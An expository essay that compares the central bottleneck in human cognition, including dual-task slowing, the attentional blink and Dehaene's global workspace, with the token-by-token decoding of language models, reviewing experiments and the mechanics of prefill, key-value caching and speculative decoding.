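# Human central processing bottlenecks and token-by-token decoding in language models

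## The two kinds of seriality and what it would take for them to match

In cognitive psychology, a central bottleneck is a stage between perception and movement that handles one decision at a time, so a second decision must wait. Psychologists proposed it to explain why people slow down when they do two simple tasks at once. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has since linked it to consciousness, arguing that people take in many things in parallel but become aware of roughly one at a time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also mix parallel and serial work. They process a whole question at once and then write the answer one small piece at a time. This resemblance is hard to evaluate because things can happen one at a time for quite different reasons.

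A driver who is answering a passenger's question when the brake lights of the car ahead come on tends to brake late, despite seeing the lights and having braked thousands of times before. *Central interference in driving*, a simulator experiment from the University of California, San Diego, tested a similar situation. Participants indicated, by hand or by voice, how many times a signal had occurred, and also braked when the lead car's brake lights came on. The experimenters varied the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time between the starts of the two stimuli. The shorter the SOA, the later people braked. Responding by hand or voice doesn't physically obstruct the foot, so psychologists look for the cause of such delays somewhere in the processing between the eyes and the muscles.

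A 2026 lecture at Princeton University uses the example of someone asking a language model for the day of Dean's Date, a deadline in the university's calendar. The model has the whole question from the start, but it writes the answer in pieces, first "May", then "5th", then "2026". Each piece is a token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes. There is a wait here too, since "2026" cannot appear until "5th" has. But the driver's delay occurs because two unrelated demands conflict, whereas the model's tokens are successive parts of a single answer. The order of the tokens does not show whether two unrelated demands would also conflict inside the model.

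### Access consciousness and the workspace

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two things that the word "consciousness" covers. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, regardless of what, if anything, it feels like. Block gave speech the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees, though he thought speech was often the best practical guide to it.

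Block's examples show how experience and access might occur separately. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet can often guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block does not count this as access because, although the information affects the guess, the patient cannot reason from it until he has heard his own guess and believed it.

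Researchers still dispute whether people experience more than they can access. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, trace the argument to a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could report about four letters in all. But if a tone played after the letters vanished indicated one row, they could report the letters in that row, whichever row it was. Some philosophers conclude that people experience more letters than they can report. Others reply that the late tone may change what people consciously see.

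The comparison with language models doesn't require settling that, because access consciousness is a functional notion, meaning that it depends on what a representation does within a system. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, also takes no position on subjective experience. It describes a set of internal representations, the "J-space", that are poised to be put into words. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains that, for Block, being poised to do something means being disposed to do it in a certain way. A content can therefore be access-conscious even if nobody ever utters it, so the tokens a language model produces are at best evidence of what was available inside it.

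Dehaene's theory concerns how access works in the brain. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) described many specialised networks that work in parallel and unconsciously. They proposed that information becomes conscious when attention amplifies the activity of the neurons representing it into brain-wide activity, which makes the information available to many other processes. They called the structure that does this the global neuronal workspace. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, by Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, explains why an organism would have such a workspace. An organism can entertain many interpretations of its surroundings unconsciously, but it has to settle on one course of action. In their example, a car's electronics register that fuel is low and switch on a warning light, but nothing more follows. A driver who becomes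 aware of the light can remember it, mention it, and act on it.

Dehaene (2026) summarizes his theory as "a massively parallel architecture with a central bottleneck" in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture on the timing of conscious processing. The evidence comes largely from brain recordings. One of the theory's rivals, which Sergent and de Vignemont call the local recurrency hypothesis, ties conscious perception to loops among sensory areas, independently of attention. On that view, a bottleneck could limit what people report without limiting what they experience.

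### How a language model writes an answer

Most current language models, GPT, Claude and Gemma among them, generate text from left to right, as course notes from Calvin University explain. The technical name is autoregressive decoding: the system chooses one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of the whole answer is then a product of probabilities for single tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

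p(May 5th 2026 | question) = p(May | question) × p(5th | question, May) × p(2026 | question, May 5th)

Software splits the question into tokens, and the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the vector at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. At the top, a fixed matrix can use the vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

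A forward pass runs through the layers in order, because each needs the output of the one below, but each layer processes all the positions in the prompt in parallel. So Gschwind, in *AI*, an article on the engineering of running trained models, treats reading the prompt as a single, highly parallel step, which engineers call "prefill".

At the end of prefill, the model has probabilities for the first token of the answer. A sampling rule picks one token, say "May", and drops the other candidates. The system appends "May" to the text, and another forward pass gives probabilities for the next token.

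The system avoids repeating all its earlier work at every step by storing some of the results. In each layer, attention lets a position draw on the positions before it, using two vectors for every earlier token: a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to that token, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. No position draws on later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The system stores them in a key-value cache, and each new pass has to compute only the newest position. By Gschwind's account, this divides the bulk of the computation by the length of the text, reducing it to about a thousandth for a text of 1,000 tokens. The cache takes up more memory with every token.

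Two things carry over from one step to the next: the chosen token, which is a single item from the vocabulary, and the cache, which stores results from every layer for every earlier position. The token, which returns to the model as input, is like the guess of Block's blindsight patient, who can reason from it only after hearing himself make it. The comparison doesn't cover the cache, which lets later steps use intermediate results that never appeared in the text.

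"One token at a time" also needs qualifying, because companies have found ways to speed up the loop. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes a block of candidate tokens and the large model checks the whole block in a single forward pass, keeping the longest valid run from the start of the block. *Accelerating Diffusion Sampling via Speculative Draft Trees* (2026) states that a correction step gives the output exactly the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. In multi-token prediction, a model proposes several future tokens from one shared internal representation. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that frontier models now ship with modules that do this.

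A forward pass can thus yield several tokens, but each token still depends on the ones before it. The system can accept "2026" only as a continuation of "May 5th", even if it checks all three tokens together. The serial part of decoding is better understood as the order in which the system commits to tokens than as the number of forward passes.

### Four marks of the human bottleneck

People and models are both serial at some stage, but this is very little evidence that the two kinds of seriality match, since unrelated systems such as printers are serial too. The human bottleneck has four more specific features, and each suggests something to look for in a model.

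When two demands come close together, the second item is delayed or lost. The delay is called the psychological refractory period (PRP), the slowing of the second of two responses when their stimuli nearly coincide. The loss is called the attentional blink, the failure to report a second target shown within about half a second of the first in a rapid stream. Dehaene attributes both to the same conflict between stimuli. A second stimulus that stays visible receives central processing late, while one that other images quickly overwrite may never receive it. Clock time is an awkward measure of these effects in a language model, since a forward pass runs through the same number of layers whether the text contains one task or two. A delay would have to appear as extra tokens or layers before the second answer was ready. A loss would appear as a wrong or missing answer, and attributing it to the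 other task would require a comparison with the same task done alone.

The human limit is at a central stage, while early processing continues. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, located "a stubborn bottleneck" in the choice of actions and probably in memory retrieval generally. A driver sees the brake lights before that stage and moves the foot after it. Dehaene's theory likewise predicts that a collision between tasks should delay or abolish only the late part of the brain's response to the second stimulus. To match, a language model would have to take in both tasks normally and then show interference between them at some intermediate point. Misreading a crowded prompt would not count, nor would having both answers ready and only needing to write them in order.

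The bottleneck limits what a person can report and use flexibly. On Dehaene's account, the second stimulus waits in a nonconscious buffer, so the brain has the information before the person knows about it or can do anything deliberate with it. The counterpart in a model would be information that researchers can recover from the internal vectors but that the model cannot yet state or reason with, because something else occupies whatever makes information available. Researchers would have to find this information in the model and show that it was temporarily unavailable, and why.

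Well-practised tasks partly escape the bottleneck. Dehaene, in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, holds that virtually every automatised chain of processors in the cortex can operate unconsciously, and quotes William James's 1890 remark that in habitual action consciousness "sinks to a minimum". But the driver's braking still slowed, though braking is about as practised as a skill gets. In a model, then, interference should shrink as a task becomes familiar, though it may not vanish. It is less clear what should count as practice. Further training changes the model's weights, whereas worked examples in the prompt add only to the text and the cache, so the two might well give different results.

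Delay or loss is the easiest of these marks to find and the least informative, because almost any overloaded system drops or postpones something. The central locus and the tie to report are much harder to establish, and these are the marks that connect the human bottleneck to access consciousness.

### Two separate questions

Decoding could match the human bottleneck in performance, by reproducing its capacity limit, and in arrangement, by reproducing its division between serial and parallel work. The capacity limit would match if a model that had to deal with two tasks at once did worse on one because of the other, as people do, and if this interference bore the four marks. The division would match if the serial part of the model occupied the place that the conscious stage has in Dehaene's picture, where many parallel processes compete to supply a single content and the winner is sent back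 to all of them.

A serial stage and a capacity limit can occur separately. A library that answers enquiries by telegraph has a serial stage, because the line carries one character at a time however many clerks work on a reply. But the line's slowness does not show how many enquiries the clerks can consider together. Two taps on one narrow pipe have a capacity limit without a serial stage, since both can run at once, each more weakly. The two also require different evidence. Giving models two tasks and measuring their errors bears on the capacity limit. The division of labour depends on how the decoder works and what happens in its layers, which a model's answers alone cannot reveal.

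## Reaction-time experiments with two tasks

Psychologists usually study the delay with tasks much simpler than driving. A participant hears a tone and presses one of two keys depending on its pitch. A moment later a letter appears on a screen, and the participant names it aloud. The experimenter asks for both responses as quickly as possible, with priority to the tone, and varies the SOA. When the stimuli are a second or more apart, people name the letter at nearly their normal speed. When the letter follows the tone by only 50 ms, they can take a few hundred milliseconds longer to name it, although they respond to the tone about as fast as they do with the longer gap.

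According to Pashler, Telford first demonstrated this slowing in 1931 and named it after the refractory period of neurons, the brief interval after firing when a neuron is hard to fire again. The analogy is loose, because a neuron in that state ignores an ordinary stimulus, while a person responds to it late. Telford's participants only had to react, not choose between responses. In 1952 Welford argued that the delay came from a bottleneck in choosing the response, an idea Craik had hinted at in 1947. In 1963 Creamer and Borger found the effect in tasks that did require a choice, with one visual and one auditory stimulus. From 1984 onwards, Pashler and others tested Welford's idea by making one part of a task longer and measuring how this changed response times.

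Surprise cannot explain the delay in choice tasks. Bertelson kept the SOA the same throughout a block of trials, so participants knew when the second stimulus would come, but they still responded to it slowly. Most of the delay disappears, however, if the first stimulus requires no response. The delay also occurs when the two tasks use different senses and different limbs. Experimenters have found it with eye movements and keypresses, and with spoken and foot responses.

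Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, used two fairly hard tasks. Their 26 participants answered each of eight sounds with a particular eye movement and each of eight colours with a particular finger. At an SOA of 1,500 ms, the second response took 1,072 ms on average, about the same as when people did one task alone. At an SOA of 300 ms, it took 1,607 ms. The first response was only 32 ms slower at the short SOA than at the long one.

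### Three stages and the waiting time

The standard model divides each task into perception (A), a central stage in which the person chooses the response (B), and movement (C). Perception and movement can overlap with any part of the other task, but the two central stages cannot overlap.

The first task leaves the central stage A1 + B1 after the first stimulus. Counted from the second stimulus, which comes later by the SOA, that moment is A1 + B1 − SOA. The second task also has to finish its own perception, A2, before it can enter. It therefore enters at whichever of the two moments is later, and its reaction time is

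RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

The first task never waits, so RT1 = A1 + B1 + C1.

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 ms, the central stage 200 ms and movement 100 ms. Either task alone takes 400 ms. At an SOA of 50 ms, the central stage becomes free 250 ms after the second stimulus, so RT2 is 250 + 200 + 100 = 550 ms. At an SOA of 300 ms, the first task finishes its central stage before the second task reaches its own, so RT2 is 100 + 200 + 100 = 400 ms. Below an SOA of 200 ms, each millisecond cut from the SOA adds a millisecond to RT2. Pashler reports that real data often come close to this one-for-one increase.

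At the 50 ms SOA, the second task finishes perception after 100 ms but can't enter the central stage until 250 ms. Psychologists call this 150 ms wait "slack". If a fainter letter makes perception 80 ms longer, the response isn't delayed, because the extra time fits into the slack. A harder rule that makes choosing the response 80 ms longer delays the response by 80 ms, because that work starts only after the wait. The table shows the formula's results when one stage takes 80 ms longer.

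| Stage made 80 ms longer | RT1 | RT2 at SOA 50 | RT2 at SOA 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 550 | 400 |
| Perception, second task (A2) | 400 | 550 | 480 |
| Central stage, second task (B2) | 400 | 630 | 480 |
| Perception or central stage, first task (A1 or B1) | 480 | 630 | 400 |
| Movement, first task (C1) | 480 | 550 | 400 |

Pashler compares this to a bank with a single teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while the teller serves someone else loses no time, but any extra time at the window makes the visit longer.

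Researchers can use reaction times in this way to locate a stage that nobody can observe directly. If perception were the bottleneck, perception of the second stimulus would have to wait, and a faint letter would add the full 80 ms to the second reaction time at every SOA. If movement were the only bottleneck, people could choose the second response during the wait, and a harder rule would add less time at short SOAs. With the durations above, it would add 30 ms at an SOA of 50 ms and 80 ms at an SOA of 300 ms. The bottleneck therefore lies after the stages whose extra time disappears at short SOAs, and no later than the first stage whose extra time remains in full.

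### What happened when experimenters lengthened each stage

In several experiments that Pashler reviews, researchers made the second stimulus fainter. This slowed responses to it less at short SOAs (the intervals between the onsets of the two stimuli) than at long ones, as expected if perception of the second stimulus continues while the second task waits for central processing.

Experiments on the choice of response gave the opposite result. McCann and Johnston showed people shapes of different sizes, each with its own key. The keys either followed the order of the sizes or were assigned arbitrarily. The arbitrary assignment made the second response about 60 ms slower at both short and long SOAs. In another experiment, people either named the highest digit in a display or pressed a button for it. Naming was more than 100 ms faster, but the SOA had much the same effect on both.

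Pashler tested whether a first task delays perception in a second, measuring accuracy because reaction times might not reveal such a delay. Participants responded quickly to a tone and also saw a brief display of coloured letters. A mask, a pattern that interrupts further processing of an image, soon covered the letters. Participants then said, without time pressure, whether the display had contained a green T among green Os and red Ts. If the search had had to wait for the tone task, the mask would have ruined it when the display closely followed the tone, but accuracy hardly fell. De Jong and Sweet later found larger losses when they put unusual stress on speed in the first task. Pashler attributes these losses to poorer preparation for the search.

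The central stage does more than choose a movement. Carrier and Pashler had people memorise pairs of words and, as the second task, recall the partner of a given word. People took longer to recall pairs they had studied less, and the extra time was the same at every SOA, so memory retrieval also seems to wait for the first task's central stage. Mentally rotating a letter to see whether it is a mirror image gave a similar result. Deliberately manipulating an image therefore seems to need the central stage, though recognising a familiar letter apparently doesn't.

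Another experiment tested whether the wait comes from loading a new rule for the second task. Participants responded to ten letters in a row under one unchanging rule, sometimes with a preview of the next letter. With a preview, making the letters harder to perceive no longer slowed them, but making the response harder to choose slowed them as much as it did without a preview. So people choose one response at a time even when the rule stays the same. But Pashler thinks preparing two rules at once causes a separate, smaller delay that can affect both tasks.

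These results concern the order of mental operations and don't require a single brain region that makes choices. Pashler notes that the bottleneck mechanism could be widely distributed, or that separate processes could inhibit each other.

### Postponement as a strategy

The usual instructions tell people to give priority to the first task, and David Meyer and David Kieras argued that people postpone the second task to comply. In their account, practice turns verbal instructions into rules of the form "if this stimulus, then that response", and the mind can apply the rules for two tasks at the same time. An executive process holds the second task back when the situation requires it. *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action* reports that computational models based on this account fit reaction times and errors in the PRP procedure well.

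Their group then tried to eliminate the delay. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001), students heard a tone and saw a visual pattern at the same time. They said "one", "two" or "three" according to the pitch and pressed one of three keys according to the position of a letter O. Neither task had priority, students could respond in any order, and they earned money for fast correct answers. In the second session, the first to combine the tasks, the spoken response took 725 ms with both tasks and 604 ms alone. By the fifth session, when each student had performed each task about 2,000 times, the spoken response took 456 ms with both tasks and 445 ms alone, and the keypress took 283 ms with both tasks and 279 ms alone.

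Schumacher and colleagues next gave the same people a standard PRP experiment, with the tone first and the keypress second. The keypress was slow again at short SOAs, and errors on it rose from 2.6% to 12%. They concluded that the delay came from the instructions, because the same people had just shown they could do both tasks at once.

Defenders of the bottleneck reply that practice may have hidden it. Fischer and Plessow (2015) explain in *Efficient multitasking* that practice shortens the stages of a task, so two tasks may no longer need the central stage at the same time. Suppose practice has cut the central stage of the keypress task to 50 ms, and perceiving the O takes 100 ms and perceiving the tone 150 ms. The keypress task then leaves the central stage at 150 ms, just as the tone task is ready to enter. Neither task waits, although the stage still handles only one at a time. The practised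 keypress took about 280 ms and the spoken response about 450 ms, which is consistent with such timings. A hidden bottleneck would also explain why the delay returned in the PRP experiment, where the slower task went first and occupied the central stage when the keypress task needed it.

Schumacher and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In a third experiment, they made the assignment of positions to keys incompatible, so that choosing a key took longer. After six sessions, each task took about 466 to 469 ms alone, and doing both together added 96 ms to the spoken response and 56 ms to the keypress. The averages still show a slowdown, but some individuals had almost none. Their results are better evidence against a permanent bottleneck than the averages of the first experiment, because two tasks of similar length are more likely to require central processing at the same time.

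A practised task might also stop using the central stage. If the pairing is natural, such as pressing the key that matches a position, seeing the stimulus might lead directly to the movement, without any deliberate choice. *Attentional Limitations in Doing Two Tasks at Once* describes solid evidence that people can bypass the bottleneck completely in the laboratory under favourable combinations of conditions. A bypass would show that some tasks no longer need the stage, but not that the stage can work on two tasks at once. A shorter delay after practice could therefore mean that the central stage takes less time, that a task no longer uses it, or that people make both choices at the same time.

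### Sharing instead of queueing

Other theories also limit central processing but don't require one task to wait for the other. Navon and Miller, and Tombu and Jolicœur, argued that two tasks can go through the central stage at the same time, each more slowly because they share a fixed capacity. A strict bottleneck is then the special case in which the first task uses all the capacity until it finishes.

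The time of the second response alone may not distinguish the two theories. For example, the tasks might split the capacity equally whenever both need it. With the earlier durations and an SOA of 50 ms, the first task would enter the central stage at 100 ms and have it alone for 50 ms. It would then do its remaining 150 ms of work at half speed and leave at 450 ms, so RT1 would rise from 400 to 550 ms. By then the second task would have done 150 of its 200 ms of work. It would finish the rest at full speed by 500 ms, and after its movement RT2 would be 550 ms, the same as with a queue. An 80/20 split would make RT1 about 438 ms and leave RT2 at 550 ms. Adding 80 ms to perception of the second stimulus would still not change RT2, and adding 80 ms to the second task's central stage would still lengthen RT2 by 80 ms. The experiments above are therefore good evidence for where the limit lies,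 but much weaker evidence that the work there is strictly serial.

The first response is more informative, because a shorter SOA should slow it if the tasks share capacity but should not affect it under a strict bottleneck. Strobach, Schütz and Schubert (2015), in *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures*, collected 149 PRP experiments that reported statistics for both speed and errors in the first task. In 100 of them (67%), a shorter SOA made the first task slower, less accurate or both.

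The size of the effect matters too, and counting significant results doesn't measure it. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the first response slowed by 32 ms and the second by 535 ms. If perception takes equally long in both tasks, the formula implies a central stage of about 835 ms. Under the simple sharing model, the first task would then have kept about 94% of the capacity. Sharing this uneven is hard to distinguish from a queue with minor interference.

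Pashler told people to give two tasks equal weight, to encourage more even sharing between them, and varied which stimulus came first. When the stimuli were simultaneous, some participants held back one response and produced both together. Most participants' responses formed two distinct peaks, as they would if people finished choosing one response before starting to choose the other. Pashler also rejects the common argument that smooth shifts in performance from one task towards another are evidence of sharing. A plumber can divide a day between two households in any proportion while working in only one house at a time.

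Other comparisons favour resource sharing. In *Separating Limits on Preparation Versus Online Processing in Multitasking Paradigms*, Mittelstädt and Miller (2017) examined whether poorer preparation could explain slow first responses in the PRP procedure, which would be consistent with a bottleneck. They presented their results as evidence for shared resources. But Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Miller (2022) acknowledge that many findings are in principle compatible with both views.

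### Paying people to work in parallel

Yue and colleagues argue that queueing two tasks is not a strategy for working efficiently, because people keep doing it even when working on the tasks in parallel is more efficient and earns money.

In this test, participants heard one of eight sounds and pressed a key with a different finger for each. They also saw a red or green disc, to which they said "Bah" or "Koe". They always had to answer the disc first, even when it appeared 300 ms after the sound. In that condition, someone who could work on both tasks in parallel could start on the sound at once, and would press the key as quickly as when both stimuli came together. Someone working serially would not start on the sound until they had chosen the spoken response, and would press the key 300 ms later relative to the sound. The experimenters explained this to the participants and paid them 7.8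 cents for each correct keypress within a deadline.

In the first version of the experiment, the keypress came 208 ms later, with more errors. With a more lenient deadline, it came 288 ms later, close to the serial prediction. In a third version, people had more practice and the difference shrank to 137 ms, but they also responded to the disc 118 ms faster and less accurately, which would have shortened the wait for the sound.

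Money and a clear explanation did not get people to do the two tasks in parallel, which counts against the idea that people queue tasks merely because it is efficient. But the three versions had only 12, 8 and 9 participants. The experimenters also chose awkward pairings, with manual responses to sounds and spoken responses to visual stimuli, to make sure that both tasks used the central stage, and they did not claim that parallel work is never possible. During the 300 ms before the disc appeared, no other task occupied the central stage, yet people seem to have used it little for the sound. A bottleneck explains why they could not make two choices at once, but not why they left the stage idle. They may have kept it free for the disc, which would itself be a kind of scheduling.

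### Leaks between tasks and interference in movement

Tasks with similar responses provide a different kind of evidence. In an experiment by Hommel, which Fischer and Plessow describe, people pressed a left or right key to indicate the colour of a letter and then said "left" or "right" to indicate its identity. They pressed the left key faster when they were about to say "left" than when they were about to say "right". The second response was thus influencing the first before the first was complete, which shouldn't happen if the second task is simply waiting.

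Bottleneck theorists answer by dividing the central stage in two. A stimulus may activate its associated responses without any limit, so that several are active at once, but selecting one of them remains serial. This fits Hommel's result but makes the bottleneck narrower than the one Welford proposed. It also means that much of the work on the second task, beyond recognising the stimulus, may continue during the wait.

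The model has the opposite difficulty with movement, which it allows to overlap with everything. Pashler and Christian had people answer the first stimulus with either one keypress or a sequence of three. The sequence took 489 ms longer than the single keypress but delayed a spoken second response by only 64 ms, so most of the movement overlapped with the second task. But when the second response was a keypress with the other hand, people nearly always finished the sequence first. *Motor Limitation in Dual-Task Processing Under Ballistic Movement Conditions* (2006) also reports that the second reaction slowed as the first movement took longer, and concludes that carrying out a response can be part of the bottleneck.

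*Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* (Jung, Martin and Ruthruff, 2020) distinguishes two explanations for this interference. The first movement may directly delay the second, or people may monitor their first response as they make it, which may delay the choice of the second response. If monitoring causes the delay, the interference would still be central, though it would start during a movement.

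Klapp, Maslovat and Jagacinski go further and place the whole bottleneck just before movement. The Psychonomic Society's *Tracking down the bottleneck* summarises their account, in which people can choose two responses in parallel but can program the timing of only one at a time. Their account is hard to reconcile with the experiment on shapes and keys. If people could choose the second response while they waited, the arbitrary rule should have slowed them by less than 60 ms at short SOAs.

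### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still present several of these explanations. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) contrasts the structural bottleneck with a strategic decision to work serially, and *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026) contrasts the bottleneck with shared capacity. Researchers agree much more about where the limit is, and most of these models place it at the choice of a response. Fischer and Plessow had already argued that asking whether people work serially or in parallel is too simple, because people shift between the two as conditions change.

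den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, looked for such shifts from one trial to the next. They reanalysed brain recordings from 24 people who judged the colour of a square and then the pitch of a tone. A statistical model estimated when an encoding, a central and a response operation began in each task. At an SOA of 1,200 ms, nearly all trials followed one order, with the first task complete before the second began. At 300 ms, six orders occurred, and people differed in which they used most. The orders also went with different speeds in the first task, although its average reaction time was almost the same at both SOAs, 567 and 571 ms. den Otter and colleagues conclude that no fixed processing architecture exists.

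This goes beyond what the orders show. The strict bottleneck model allows people to perceive the second stimulus during the first task, and to start choosing the second response while the first movement is under way. Ordinary variation in how long each stage takes would therefore produce three of the six orders. In two more, the second task's central operation starts before the first task's response operation. The strict model can explain these only if the recorded response operation occurs partway through the movement stage, not at its start. In the remaining order, the second task's central operation starts before the first task's central operation, which breaks the expected sequence. But the method detects only when an operation begins, not how long it lasts, so even in this order one central operation might have ended before the other started. The direction of cause in the link with speed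 may also be reversed, since a slow first response leaves more time for the second task to begin before it. Den Otter and colleagues say they did not test whether the individual operations overlapped, and suggest using the intervals between them to find out.

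## Rapid-stream experiments and the attentional blink

In two-task experiments, the second stimulus usually remains available until the person can deal with it. In rapid-stream experiments, letters, words or pictures instead appear one after another at the same spot on a screen, about ten a second, and each masks the one before. Participants look for two targets in the stream and report them afterwards, without time pressure. The experimenter varies the lag, the position of the second target (T2) counted from the first (T1), and plots how often people report T2 at each lag. At lag 1, T2 directly follows T1, while at lag 3 there are two distractors between them.

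People can often pick out a single target at this speed, but they have trouble with a second. Broadbent and Broadbent (1987), in *From detection to identification*, showed 20 volunteers lists of twelve five-letter words at 80 ms a word. Two words in each list were in capitals, and participants knew there would always be two. They tried to write both down, and did so correctly on about 6% of trials.

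| Time from T1 to T2 | T1 reported | T2 reported | T2 reported when T1 was right | T2 reported when T1 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 ms (adjacent) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 58% |
| 160 ms | 60% | 15% | 9% | 20% |
| 240 ms | 54% | 16% | 10% | 21% |
| 320 ms | 45% | 14% | 20% | 13% |

People did better on T2 when it directly followed T1, but mostly on trials where they had missed T1. The Broadbents suggested that whichever of two neighbouring words a person encodes first shuts out the other.

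The difficulty of remembering one word while searching for another can't be why people missed T2. The Broadbents tested this with longer lists, at 120 ms a word. At a gap of 240 ms, nobody reported T2. At 480 ms some people did, and by 720 ms reporting T1 no longer made reporting T2 any less likely, even though people still had to remember T1.

Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell named the attentional blink in 1992. Their participants watched about eleven letters a second, identified the only white one and said whether a black X had followed it. They often missed an X that came between about 180 and 450 ms after the white letter, but not one that came much later or immediately after it (at lag 1). Psychologists call this last exception "lag-1 sparing". When participants could ignore the white letter, they detected the X well at every lag, so the white letter had not simply hidden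 it from view. The loss also disappeared when a blank gap immediately followed the white letter.

Grassi and colleagues repeated the 1992 study in 2020. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, classifies the outcome as mixed. In one experiment, the loss was about as large and lasted about as long as in the original, but its timing, the overall accuracy and the lag-1 sparing differed.

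Dehaene holds that a blink requires only that the person consciously perceives T1, even if they have no task to do on it. He cites experiments by Nieuwenstein and colleagues in which a barely visible T1 caused a blink only when people saw it. Raymond's control condition is hard to reconcile with this, since people presumably saw the white letter they were ignoring. The Broadbents' last experiment also seems to conflict with it, because a T1 that people failed to report could still impair their report of the next target. People reported 49% of capitalised words that had no target before them, but only 19% of those that followed a capitalised word they had missed. A missed animal name in lower case had no reliable effect. However, people may have been conscious of the capitalised words they missed, because someone can notice that a word is in capitals without managing to read it, while noticing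 an animal name requires reading it at least partly.

### What happens to a missed word

The Broadbents thought the limit lay in identifying the word. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996) argued in *Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink* that it comes later. They measured the N400, a brain wave that peaks about 400 ms after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. In a version of the design that the group published in 1998, each trial began with a context word such as SHOE. A stream of letter strings followed, with a row of identical digits as T1 and a red word as T2. The red word was either related to the context word (SOCK) or unrelated (DESK). At the end, people said whether the digit was odd or even and whether the red word was related to the context word.

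Participants judged the word much less accurately at lag 3 than at lags 1 and 8, but the N400 was the same size at all three. To respond differently to SOCK and DESK after SHOE, the brain must have recognised the word and worked out some of its meaning. If the person still can't use that meaning a second or two later, the loss must have happened between recognition and memory or report.

This result is more striking because the blink was large. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points on a question that people could guess correctly half the time. If people guessed whenever they missed the word, the share of trials on which they knew the answer fell by about 50 percentage points. An N400 that depended on awareness should therefore have shrunk a great deal.

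Other laboratories have often failed to find the same result. Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, used pairs of photographs, such as a doghouse in a yard followed by a dog in a kitchen. In three experiments with 20 people each, a relation between the pictures affected the N400 only when people had identified the picture in the blink. When they had missed that picture, even exact repetition had no measurable effect. People are about as practised at recognising scenes as at any visual skill, so practice alone does not seem to protect a stimulus from the blink.

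The results with words conflict too. Guida and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reported three words from a stream, and did better on the third when it was related to the second, even if they had missed the second. But several N400 studies of missed words found no such effect. One explanation is that T1 sometimes takes up so much attention that little remains for recognising T2. Giesbrecht, Sy and Elliott (2007), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for Both Perceptual and Postperceptual Selection during the Attentional Blink*, found that the N400 effect survived during the blink when T1 was easy to perceive but vanished when T1 was harder. A follow-up by the same group found no such difference, but in that study the harder T1 didn't deepen the blink either. T1 difficulty also doesn't explain all the results, since one of the studies without an N400 effect had a blink of only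 about 10 points.

A 2022 review by Zivony and Lamy, which Guida and colleagues endorse, concluded that most studies find a smaller N400 during the blink. Guida and colleagues add that a missing N400 doesn't prove that the brain failed to extract the word's meaning, because the blink might stop the meaning from reaching whatever generates the wave. The original finding therefore shows only that people can sometimes extract the meaning of a word they can't report. The evidence for a limit after early vision is much firmer. The brain's first visual responses to T2 are normal during the blink, and *The time course of attention engagement* (Schiano Lomoriello, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later response, a sign that attention has engaged with T2, also persists.

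### Two stages, types and tokens

Chun and Potter (1995), in *A 2-stage model for multiple-target detection in rapid serial visual presentation*, proposed the two-stage account on which most later work builds. In the first stage, people recognise every item in the stream quickly and in parallel, but each item leaves only a brief trace that the next can overwrite. A second stage, with limited capacity, makes a target's trace stable enough to report. If T2 arrives while this stage is still processing T1, it has to wait, and its trace may not last. The seven experiments behind the model used letters as targets among other characters. The blink depended on how easily people could tell T1 from the item straight after it, which is consistent with the model if a confusable neighbour makes T1 take longer to process.

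Suppose items appear every 100 ms, recognition takes 100 ms, the second stage then works on T1 for 500 ms, and a trace lasts 150 ms after recognition. T2 at lag 2 waits 300 ms and is lost. At lag 3 it waits 200 ms and is also lost. At lag 4 it waits 100 ms and survives, and from lag 5 it doesn't wait at all. Random variation in these times would turn the abrupt recovery at lag 4 into the gradual recovery that experiments show.

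The same arithmetic wrongly predicts that people do worst at lag 1, where T2 would wait 400 ms. Chun and Potter added that attention opens briefly to admit items to the second stage, and closes slowly enough for the item after T1 to enter along with T1.

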